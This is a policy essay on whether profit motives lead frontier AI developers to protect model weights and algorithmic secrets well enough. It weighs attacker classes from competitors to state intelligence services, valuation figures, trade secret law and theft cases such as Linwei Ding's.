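# Commercial Protection of Trade Secrets as a Motive for Frontier AI Security, and Where It Stops

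## The secrets, the attackers and the claim that profit is protection enough

In AI policy, a frontier developer is a company whose AI models match or exceed the most capable ones at the time it builds them. A handful of companies qualify, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Much of what they own is information, namely their trained models and the methods for making them. The law protects such information as a trade secret if it is valuable and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Legal protection does not physically stop a thief, though, and the possible thieves include rival companies, criminal gangs, the developer's own employees and foreign intelligence services.

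Governments therefore have to decide whether to set security rules for these companies or trust them to protect their own property. One argument for trusting them is that the secrets are worth so much money that the companies will guard them well without any order from a government. This is probably right up to a point, but how far it holds depends on which secrets are at stake and, even more, on who is trying to steal them.

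### What there is to steal

In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) listed what China may want to take: model weights, the algorithms or unwritten knowledge used to train them, and the chips that models run on. A country can try to control exports of chips, but weights and methods are information, which a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original.

Model weights are the numbers that computers adjust over and over as a model trains on huge amounts of text and other data, and they hold the model's abilities. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay that urges far tighter security, describes the finished weights as "a large file on a computer". The policy research organisation RAND (2024) cited an estimate that the weights of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, take up terabytes of storage, and expected later models to be much larger. To use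 a model, a thief who has the file needs only the architecture, which is the structure that the numbers fit into, and enough computers to run it. The thief might work out the architecture from the file itself. The thief can then run the model without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to its customers.

The large size of the weights file helps the defender somewhat. A company can watch for very large transfers, and it can let most of its staff use the weights through interfaces that resist copying. Even so, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

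Algorithmic secrets are less tangible. They are the unpublished methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build or run, which RAND's researchers call algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, include methods for designing and training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it faster or getting better answers out of it. The transformer, the design beneath most current language models, was never secret, since Google researchers published it in 2017, but it shows how compact the central idea of such a method can be. Experts at a 2025 RAND workshop said that an idea of this kind could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

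Other methods are much bulkier. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much to pass on in conversation. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how much a method matters and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot assume that its most important methods are hard to steal. The methods are also spread across code on developers' machines, documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who needs them for work, so an intruder can learn about them without stealing a model's weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*.

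Stolen weights give a thief a model that is ready to run, while a stolen method is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. But that person can apply the method to successive generations of models.

### Who might steal it

Whether security is good enough depends on the attacker, and RAND's 2024 study supplied a scale that other researchers have since used. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and national security officials, and sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). It also defined five security levels for model weights (SL1 to SL5), each designed to stop the class of the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes and added five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for algorithmic secrets.

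| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Who belongs here | Matching levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by better ones | SL1, ISL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2, ISL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial espionage organisations, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | SL3, ISL3 |
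| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4, ISL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5, ISL5 |

The figures are rough, and RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum. OC3 is the most mixed class. It includes both criminal syndicates and insiders, who are employees or contractors misusing access that the company gave them. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but a senior researcher may already have access to what the syndicate would spend months trying to reach. RAND groups them because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, even though the particular measures differ. OC3 also includes organisations that specialise in industrial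 espionage, so a company that worries mainly about spies working for a competitor is worrying mainly about OC3 attackers.

The budget column can understate the difference between OC3 and OC4. The budget grows only tenfold, less than from OC2 to OC3, but the larger change is in state resources that a single operation's budget leaves out: vast existing infrastructure, legal cover for agents, and the power to intercept communications. RAND warned against judging a system's security by the price of an attack, because a state that has already paid for its tools can reuse them at little extra cost. RAND also judged that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a developer has no good reason to think they are rare.

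None of the levels guarantees complete safety. RAND defines SL3 as a system that can "likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders. An SL4 system likely stops "most" standard operations by leading state institutions. The wording is weaker still for SL5, where one could "plausibly" claim that the system stops most top-priority operations. The levels are cumulative, and the measures run from ordinary good practice at the bottom to isolated facilities and government-standard staff vetting at the top. A company can also aim for different levels for different secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at SL4 and its methods at SL2 because it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

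The framework describes what it would take to stop a given attacker, but it leaves each developer to decide which attacker to defend against, and therefore which security level to reach.

### The claim and who makes it

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, reports an argument against government involvement, which is that market and reputational incentives "already compel" frontier developers to protect their intellectual property and reduce the risks their models pose to society. Two observations support this claim. Several leading developers have published frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and many have the money and expertise to carry out security measures without government help.

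The case is stronger still because developers have already changed their behaviour as the claim predicts. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recalled in a filing to a US agency that OpenAI and Google used to publish the ideas behind their progress. OpenAI described how it used human feedback to train models to follow instructions, and Google described how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3 were later released without a detailed account of their design or training. CNAS linked this secrecy to the rising value of the intellectual property and thought the secrecy could keep competitors from catching up. Rules imposed on top of this motive might add little security and a good deal of cost. Mitch and colleagues concede that strict requirements could slow developers down, shut smaller companies out of the market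 and help foreign competitors who face no such rules.

Withholding research is evidence that companies want to protect their secrets, but it is an easy form of protection. It takes less work than publishing, and it doesn't require a company to rebuild its data centres or take access away from its own researchers. It was also only partly effective, since CNAS noted credible leaks about GPT-4.

It is harder to find someone who defends the claim under their own name. Mitch and colleagues attribute it to nobody in particular. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, names its supporters as "labs and their lobbyists", policymakers who put innovation first, and some conservatives. But Arnold, a political scientist, rejects their view, and the version he describes is broader than the commercial one. In it, companies behave responsibly because they want to avoid Chinese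 domination and technical catastrophe, which they could want without expecting to profit, and export controls provide the remaining protection.

The developers' public statements come close to the claim but don't quite make it. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In testimony to a US House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) said that the novelty of frontier AI "does not demand novel security practices", because established methods such as access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring still apply. If that is right, companies can buy much of what they need off the shelf, which supports the claim. But Meserole declined to argue for any particular policy, and did not say that companies will buy enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone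 further towards regulation. Arnold quotes Amodei as saying that a federal transparency standard would "codify what many major developers are already doing". The phrase suggests that developers do a good deal unprompted, but Amodei was using it to recommend a legal disclosure requirement, which would not by itself make anything harder to steal.

So the claim seems to serve mostly as an assumption in arguments about regulation. Mitch and colleagues set out four ways of governing AI security, ranging from government-enforced standards to self-regulation with some public help, and say the choice depends partly on whether market incentives are enough. The bodies that set up comparable regimes for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health records started from the belief that market incentives were not enough, but they were judging other industries, so their view doesn't settle the question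 for AI.

Mitch and colleagues argue that market incentives alone may not produce enough security, particularly against highly capable states, because companies in a race may come to see security as an expense that slows development. They add that a company that believes its rivals are neglecting security may have an incentive to neglect its own.

### What has to be true

Profit gives a company a reason to protect its secrets only if the secrets are valuable, a theft would destroy that value for the owner, security would prevent the theft, and the security would cost less than it saves.

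Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies' trade secrets are valuable. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, holds that the companies have "extremely valuable secrets" and that the law has strong reasons to protect them, though it criticises how far some proposed bills would go. RAND's 2024 study calls the model weights the crown jewels of an AI organisation. The main qualification is that some methods give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else discovers them independently, and a company would be right to spend little on guarding those.

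It is less obvious that a theft destroys the secrets' value to their owner, because the developer still has its weights, methods and customers. It loses money only if something further happens, for instance if a competitor uses the copy to win business or the news frightens customers away. The harm to the company is the private loss and the harm to everyone else is the external loss, and a theft can cause one without much of the other. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, describes a break-in that the public never hears about, where users and national security may suffer but the company suffers no direct financial or reputational harm. Lohn's account of Chinese motives includes both kinds of loss. American firms lose money if China uses stolen technology to strengthen its own industry and weaken them in their markets, while using it for cyber operations mostly harms the targets of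 those operations.

Whether security prevents theft depends on which attacker in the table it faces. Measures that many companies already know how to take can usually stop OC1 and OC2. States are much harder to stop, and The Cipher Brief reports that some experts think it impossible to defend internet-connected systems against them with today's commercial products and best practices. Someone can also copy some of a model's ability without a break-in, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation on an industrial scale, in breach of developers' terms of service, to speed up their own progress. Even a developer with perfectly guarded weights would be exposed to it for as long as it sold access to the model.

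The cost of security includes more than equipment and guards, because a company that sharply tightens security on its own will, Brundage argues, slow down its research and product releases. As an invented example, suppose that a theft would cost a developer $2 billion in lost business and that a package of measures cuts the chance of a theft in a given year from 5 percent to 3 percent. The package saves an expected $40 million a year. A company that cares only about profit will buy it only if it costs less than that, including the cost of delayed research. This calculation leaves out harm to anyone else. It also has to be repeated for each further measure, so a developer can have a strong commercial reason to reach SL2 but a weak one to go on to SL4.

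## What weights and algorithmic secrets are worth, and how much of that a theft destroys

An owner can value a secret by the cost of recreating it, the income it earns, or the time it keeps competitors behind. Anthropic offers the best figures for 2026 because it published its accounts in October, before selling shares to the public. For most other developers, outsiders rely on press reports and estimates.

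### What the secrets would cost to make again

The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The $4.1 billion is too high as a price for the weights because it covers the year's experiments as well as the final training runs, which produce the models a company goes on to use. Epoch AI found that final runs took less than half of research computing spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If Anthropic spent in similar proportions, the final runs for all its 2025 models cost less than about $2 billion in total.

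Most of the computing went to experiments, and what a company keeps from an experiment is mostly knowledge of what works. Measured by the computing used to produce them, the algorithmic secrets are worth more than the weights. This may overstate their value somewhat, since a latecomer can learn a good deal from published papers and from the leaders' products. Epoch AI reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore need fewer experiments, and looked for evidence of this. MiniMax did put a larger share of its computing into final runs, but Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI called the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

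Costs have risen since then. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as about three times its 2025 budget. But Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A competitor with that kind of backing could afford to rebuild either asset, but would have more trouble making up the time.

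### What the secrets earn

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). Third-quarter revenue was nearly four times the total for 2025.

Part of that money pays for computers. The research firm Sacra puts third-quarter revenue at 1.72 times Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense, which leaves about $7 billion. Salaries and all other expenses come out of that, and by Sacra's figures Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of the year. Still, $7 billion a quarter is a fair rough measure of what customers pay for Anthropic's models beyond the cost of the computers. It may be too low, because the computing expense covers research as well as serving customers.

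A set of weights earns money only while the model is on sale and customers prefer it to the alternatives, which might be a few quarters. The weights of a leading model could therefore be worth many billions of dollars on release day and very little two years later. Algorithmic secrets earn nothing directly, but a good method contributes to the income of every model the company builds with it.

### How long the secrets keep competitors behind

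In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with freely downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. The gap between one leading company and the next is presumably shorter.

Stolen weights fetch less when free models are only a few months behind. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee guessed that some countries might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but he doubted the figure, partly because a free model only a couple of months behind would do nearly as well. His reasoning is reasonable for the resale price but understates what the weights are worth to their owner. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in a quarter when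 free models were not far behind. Either customers will pay a great deal for a lead of a few months, or they are paying for something besides the model's ability, such as reliable service. In the second case, a thief with only the weights would not easily win those customers.

A lead in algorithmic secrets can be measured in computing power, because a better method lets a developer reach the same performance with less computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Over twelve months that is a gain of 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8, which they round to threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year.

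If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, a follower needs *g*^(*t*/12) times as many computers to match a developer whose methods are *t* months ahead. For a six-month lead, that multiple is the square root of *g*, which is about 1.7 if methods improve threefold a year and about 2.4 if they improve sixfold.

| Lead in methods | Worth this many times the computing power, at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
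|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 |

Suppose the leader spends $10 billion on computing for research and training. A follower six months behind would need about $17 billion to get the same results if progress continues at the slower rate, or about $24 billion at the faster one. Stealing the whole lead would save the follower $7 billion to $14 billion.

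A real thief would probably save much less. A six-month lead consists of many separate methods, and a single theft is unlikely to capture them all. The yearly rates also measure progress across the whole field, including published methods, so they are an uncertain guide to what any one company has kept secret. And because the owner keeps improving its methods, a thief who catches up in January will be behind again by July unless they keep stealing or learn to make discoveries of their own.

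Methods may matter more than outsiders used to believe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the computing used for Claude models have typically been too high, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If so, a final training run costs less than outsiders assumed, and more of a new model's advantage comes from knowing how to train it. Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because companies find new methods through experiments that require computing.

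### Weights, methods and everything else a company owns

Stolen weights are ready to run, but they are less useful for building the next model. Banerjee argues that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it, unless the developer trained it on internal documents, in which case a thief might extract secrets by questioning it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise say that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

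A stolen method is useful only to a thief with computers and engineers, so a large rival developer would probably gain more from the methods than from the weights. A criminal group or a small country would gain more from the weights, because it has no training programme to improve.

An unreleased model that is good at AI research complicates the comparison between weights and algorithmic secrets, because its weights could be used to develop new methods. Banerjee imagines a company with an internal model that makes its research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal the model, use it for its own research and perhaps overtake the leader. He considers this a better reason to steal weights than reselling them. The companies are trying to build such models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve its own successors, and notes that the company says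 it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

If each asset is valued by what a developer would lose without it, the staff are worth more than any one set of weights, though RAND's description of weights as the crown jewels suggests that nothing else is worth as much. A developer that lost its weights but kept its methods, staff and computers could train a replacement for the price of a final training run and some months of lost sales. If it kept the weights but lost its staff, free competitors might match its model within months. Staff are harder to rank against algorithmic secrets, because much of what is secret exists only in employees' heads.

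Computing capacity also seems to be worth more than the weights. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, many times its yearly revenue. An interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* pointed out that the company cannot sell its models' output without the machines to run them. Capacity has value even without a leading model. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which develops AI models itself, has started renting some of its computers to Anthropic and Google.

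Customers are valuable too, though nobody has put a separate price on them. Sacra counts more than 11,900 that each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026 and together supplied 74 percent of its revenue. Large customers like these have often built a supplier's model into their own products and procedures, and they may care which company is responsible for it. A brand's value is even harder to measure, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to send its data to a seller of stolen software.

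Weights are probably not a frontier developer's most valuable asset, but they may still deserve the most protection because they are the only major asset a thief can take whole in a single file. A thief can't copy data centres or customer contracts, and the developer still has them after a theft, which limits how much the theft can cost.

### What a theft takes from the owner

Because the owner keeps its own copy, its private loss is mainly the sales it loses to whoever uses the stolen copy and what it would have earned from the lead it no longer has. It may also have to pay to investigate the break-in and reassure customers. These sums need not be close to what the secret cost or what it earns.

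The owner's loss from a theft can differ from the thief's gain. A follower that steals a six-month lead might save $7 billion in computing, but the owner loses money only when the follower uses its improved models to take business away. That loss could be much smaller or larger than $7 billion. Banerjee mentions activists who might publish stolen weights because they believe that models should be free. They would earn nothing, but the owner would have to compete with a free copy of its own product.

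If a competitor used stolen weights to take 5 percent of Anthropic's business for six months, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. The loss would be about $0.7 billion if the company could cut its computing bill in proportion. But it has committed to much of that spending in advance, so the loss would probably be closer to $1.7 billion. However, when computing capacity is scarce and customers are waiting, new customers soon replace those who leave, and the same theft would cost the company very little.

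The measurable loss from a theft can be small, as the case of Linwei Ding shows. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to prosecutors, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that proposed to train large models itself.

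A jury convicted Ding, so the secrets were valuable enough for the law to protect. But his lawyers argued at sentencing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They cited the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company going. The judge ordered him to pay Google just over $189,000. Restitution is a narrow measure of harm, and Google may have had losses that nobody could prove, but the sum is tiny for a company that spends many billions on the technology described in the files. If Ding had found investors, engineers and a large supply of chips, the same files could have cost Google far more.

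The cost of the theft therefore depends heavily on who ends up with the secrets and what they do with them. The entries below are judgements about typical cases and assume that the thief gets something it can use.

| Thief | Private loss | External loss |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor within reach of the courts | Lost sales and lead, possibly large; the owner can sue to stop the use and recover money | Small; mostly a shift of income from one company to another |
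| Foreign competitor out of reach | Lost sales wherever the two compete, and a lead that no court can restore | Moderate; harm to the owner's national industry, and possible use without safeguards |
| Extortionist | A ransom, or the damage from publication if the owner doesn't pay; alarmed customers | Small if the secrets stay private, possibly very large if weights become public |
| State that passes secrets to its own firms | As for the foreign competitor, but later and less certain | Large; a stronger rival industry, and whatever else the state does with the secrets |
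| State that uses them for intelligence or weapons | Close to nothing if the theft stays hidden; some damage to reputation if it comes out | Possibly very large, and almost all of it falls on people outside the company |

From top to bottom, the external loss tends to grow while the private loss becomes smaller or less certain. A commercial rival hurts the owner by competing for its customers. An intelligence service that uses a stolen model to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks does not compete for those customers, so a company could lose its most capable model to such a service and still report record sales in the next quarter. The people whose networks the service enters may never have bought anything from the developer.

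Extortionists don't fit this pattern neatly. They threaten the owner directly, which gives it a strong reason to keep them out. But if they carry out the threat and publish the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and use the model, so the company's interest in preventing the theft is fairly close to the public's, at least until the ransom demand arrives. After that, the company might prefer to pay and keep quiet, even though the public would be better off knowing.

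### Whether state theft is commercial theft after all

The last two rows of the table separate a state's industrial aims from its military ones, but a defender of the commercial motive can object that states do not. A government that steals an American company's methods may give them to its own AI firms, which then compete with that company worldwide. Lohn's testimony to Congress about Chinese motives included this use. If this is common, a developer that cares only about profit has reason to fear spies as well as competitors.

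The objection is partly right, and the Ding case shows how hard it can be to tell theft for a state from theft for a start-up. Prosecutors said that documents from Zhisuan set out plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform for China's needs, and that Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge, Vince Chhabria, nevertheless saw no evidence that the people Ding worked with in China had ties to the government. It looked to him like theft for a start-up. A security team that tries to stop one kind of theft will often stop the other.

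But several things have to happen before the owner loses sales to a state's theft. The state has to share what it took, which it may not want to do with secrets that help its intelligence services. The firms that receive the secrets need enough computing power, and US export restrictions limit China's access to the most advanced chips. They also have to sell in the owner's markets before the owner's next model makes the stolen one obsolete. Suppose a foreign competitor with the secrets would cost the owner $2 billion, and there is a 30 percent chance that all of this happens after a state theft. The expected private loss is then $600 million. That is a large sum, but it stays the same if the state also uses the model to design weapons.

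Stolen weights are also risky to use commercially. Banerjee points out that a developer can train its model to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase. If a foreign service sells access to the stolen model, the developer can enter the phrase and check for that response. A state that expects diplomatic trouble from such a discovery has a reason to keep stolen weights for internal use. Banerjee also doubts that a thief short of computers could undercut the original developer's prices. Distillation may be cheaper and harder to trace for a foreign firm, and it requires no break-in.

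Methods carry no such mark, so a foreign laboratory can use a stolen training technique and claim to have discovered it independently, which might even be true. The objection is therefore much stronger for algorithmic secrets than for weights. A developer worried about foreign competition has good commercial reason to guard its methods against states, but much less commercial reason to guard its weights against a state that wants them for espionage, even though the public may have more to fear from that theft.

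### What trade secret law adds

Courts can make the thief compensate the owner for some of the loss. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has economic value because it is secret, and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. If someone steals it, the owner can sue for damages and ask a court to forbid further use, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

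Ding's trial tested all three conditions. His lawyer told the jury that none of the 105 documents at issue met any of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. The lawyer said that much of the technology was already in Google's published patents, and that staff had marked documents "Confidential" unnecessarily, including a picture of a cartoon. He also argued that the information had little economic value on its own and got its value from the billions Google had put behind it. This last point has some merit, since a supercomputer design is of limited use to anyone who cannot build one. The jury still convicted Ding on all counts.

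Google's security measures were fairly ordinary. The Justice Department's 2024 indictment lists security guards, cameras at most building entrances, badges for staff, escorts for visitors and a system that monitored and logged certain transfers of data. These measures met the legal standard for protecting trade secrets, but they did not stop one employee from copying files for a year. On RAND's scale, an insider of this kind is an OC3 attacker, far below a foreign intelligence service.

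Trade secret law sets a threshold for security. Companies have a strong reason to meet it, because those that fall short may lose the right to sue. Security well above the threshold gives them no further legal rights. A developer that moved from SL2 to SL4, for example, would have the same claim against a thief as before. The law therefore gives companies a reason to maintain basic security but almost no reason to prepare for an attack by a state.

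Legal protection for trade secrets can be weak even between American companies. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching its employees and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for it at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed xAI's amended complaint on 15 June and did not allow another.

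xAI had focused on an engineer named Li, whom OpenAI had interviewed but, by its own account, never employed. Konduparty (2026) reports that Lin concluded xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that anyone at OpenAI knew of a disclosure. She noted that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work. OpenAI said that it neither had nor wanted xAI's secrets, and the ruling gives no reason to think otherwise. But under the ruling, a company that wants the courts to protect its algorithmic secrets when a researcher changes jobs needs evidence of more than the move itself. That is much easier to find when an engineer leaves with documents than when the engineer only remembers how the training system worked.

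The law is weaker still against thieves abroad. The law firm Foley & Lardner says in *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thief or the beneficiary is out of reach of US courts. Ding was in the United States, and even so the most serious charges did not survive. A jury found him guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft counts, which need no link to a state, stood. Google detected the copying, reported it and testified, but the material was still gone, as The Next Web notes in *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

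On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding was also fined, in addition to the restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today gives it as $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

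The US government has begun to use sanctions where courts cannot help. In February 2026 it imposed the first sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual property theft. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. Sanctions may help developers a little by making investors more careful about backing companies like Zhisuan. But they do not compensate the owner of the secrets, and the government can impose them only once it knows who took the secrets and who benefited.

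## How intelligence services differ from competitors and criminals as attackers

A standard operation by a leading intelligence service, OC4 on RAND's scale, has a budget of up to $10 million. Any frontier developer could afford to spend that much spying on a rival. But money isn't the only difference between OC3 and OC4, so a company that can keep out its richest competitors may still be unable to keep out most state spies.

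An OC4 attacker has legal cover and the power to intercept communications, neither of which a company can easily buy. An OC5 attacker also has infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades.

People are more willing to take part in an attack when they have legal cover. A company that assigned 100 employees to break into a rival for a year would be asking each of them to commit a crime, and any one of them could go to the police. Intelligence officers usually break no law of their own country by spying abroad, and they may go to prison for talking about it. A company also cannot order a telephone operator to hand over a rival's calls, whereas governments can often compel operators on their own territory, and some break into operators elsewhere. According to The Cipher Brief, one breach of US telecommunications companies was so severe that officials advised Americans to switch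 to encrypted messaging.

State and commercial attackers sometimes overlap. A company can hire industrial espionage specialists, and a state can use criminals or pass what it steals to its own firms. Still, many ordinary defences rely on the thief wanting money or fearing arrest, and they weaken when neither is true.

### Profit and patience

Much commercial security works by making theft a bad investment. Suppose a criminal group thinks it has a 20 percent chance of extorting $5 million from a developer. The attack is worth $1 million on average, so security that makes it cost more than that should send the group elsewhere. The developer may only need to be a harder target than other rich companies, since the group doesn't care who pays the ransom.

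This reasoning fails against a state that wants a particular model for its intelligence services. The state doesn't have to sell what it steals, so the company cannot work out at what cost the theft would stop being worthwhile. The state also can't get the same model by stealing from someone else. States have limited budgets and staff, so they may give a harder target lower priority, but the company cannot know how high a priority it is.

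A state may want data for reasons that have little to do with its commercial value, as a case at Twitter shows. U.S. prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of looking up users' private information and passing it to Saudi officials (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*). The users included dissidents and critics of the Saudi government (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*). A rival social network would have had little use for the details of a few dissidents' accounts, so a company that based its security on what competitors might pay for its data would have guarded them lightly.

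States can also wait, for years if the target matters enough. This patience weakens one of the best defences against criminals, prompt software updates. Updates fix flaws that the software's maker knows about, but attackers also use flaws it doesn't know about, called zero-days. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND study in which these flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. Criminals can buy zero-days too, at prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, but a state can stockpile them and save the best for an important target.

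An attacker with more time can also make more attempts. Suppose a company's defences stop 95 percent of attacks. A thief who tries once has a 5 percent chance of success, while one who tries 20 times over several years has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent. The true chance is lower if the company detects the failures and learns from them, and higher if the attacker learns faster.

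### Employees, suppliers and buildings

Companies guard against disloyal staff with background checks, confidentiality agreements and good pay. These work reasonably well against someone who lies on a CV or might sell secrets for a modest sum. An intelligence service can get round them by training its own people and helping them become strong candidates before they apply, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call candidate placement. Such a candidate may have a real degree and work history, so a background check finds nothing false. The method is expensive, but a service that uses it widely can draw on agents it trained long before it chose the target.

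A state can also pressure employees who joined honestly. High pay makes an employee expensive to bribe, but it offers little protection when a government threatens a relative living under its rule. A confidentiality agreement helps even less, because the employee already knows that handing over secrets is wrong and fears the threat more than the penalty for breaking the agreement.

According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in a filing to investors that people using false identities had sought jobs at the company and that it expected more of them. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Competitors can offer money or a better job, but they have fewer ways than state-backed actors to frighten an employee's family.

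A company could try to avoid the problem by refusing to hire anyone with ties to a rival state. Brundage considers and rejects the related idea of requiring security clearances for everyone at frontier companies, because too many of the people these companies depend on are not US citizens. There are also objections of fairness. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing on Chinese economic espionage cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

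Attackers can also reach a company through its suppliers. A company usually trusts its suppliers because they have signed contracts and want to keep its business, and a competitor would struggle to make a reputable supplier betray a customer. A state may be able to order a supplier on its territory to cooperate, or place its own people there. The state's advantage is greatest for hardware. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that tampering with hardware before delivery was much harder for weak attackers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long local presence. They thought nearly anyone could attack through software suppliers, since AI development relies heavily on code that anyone can contribute to.

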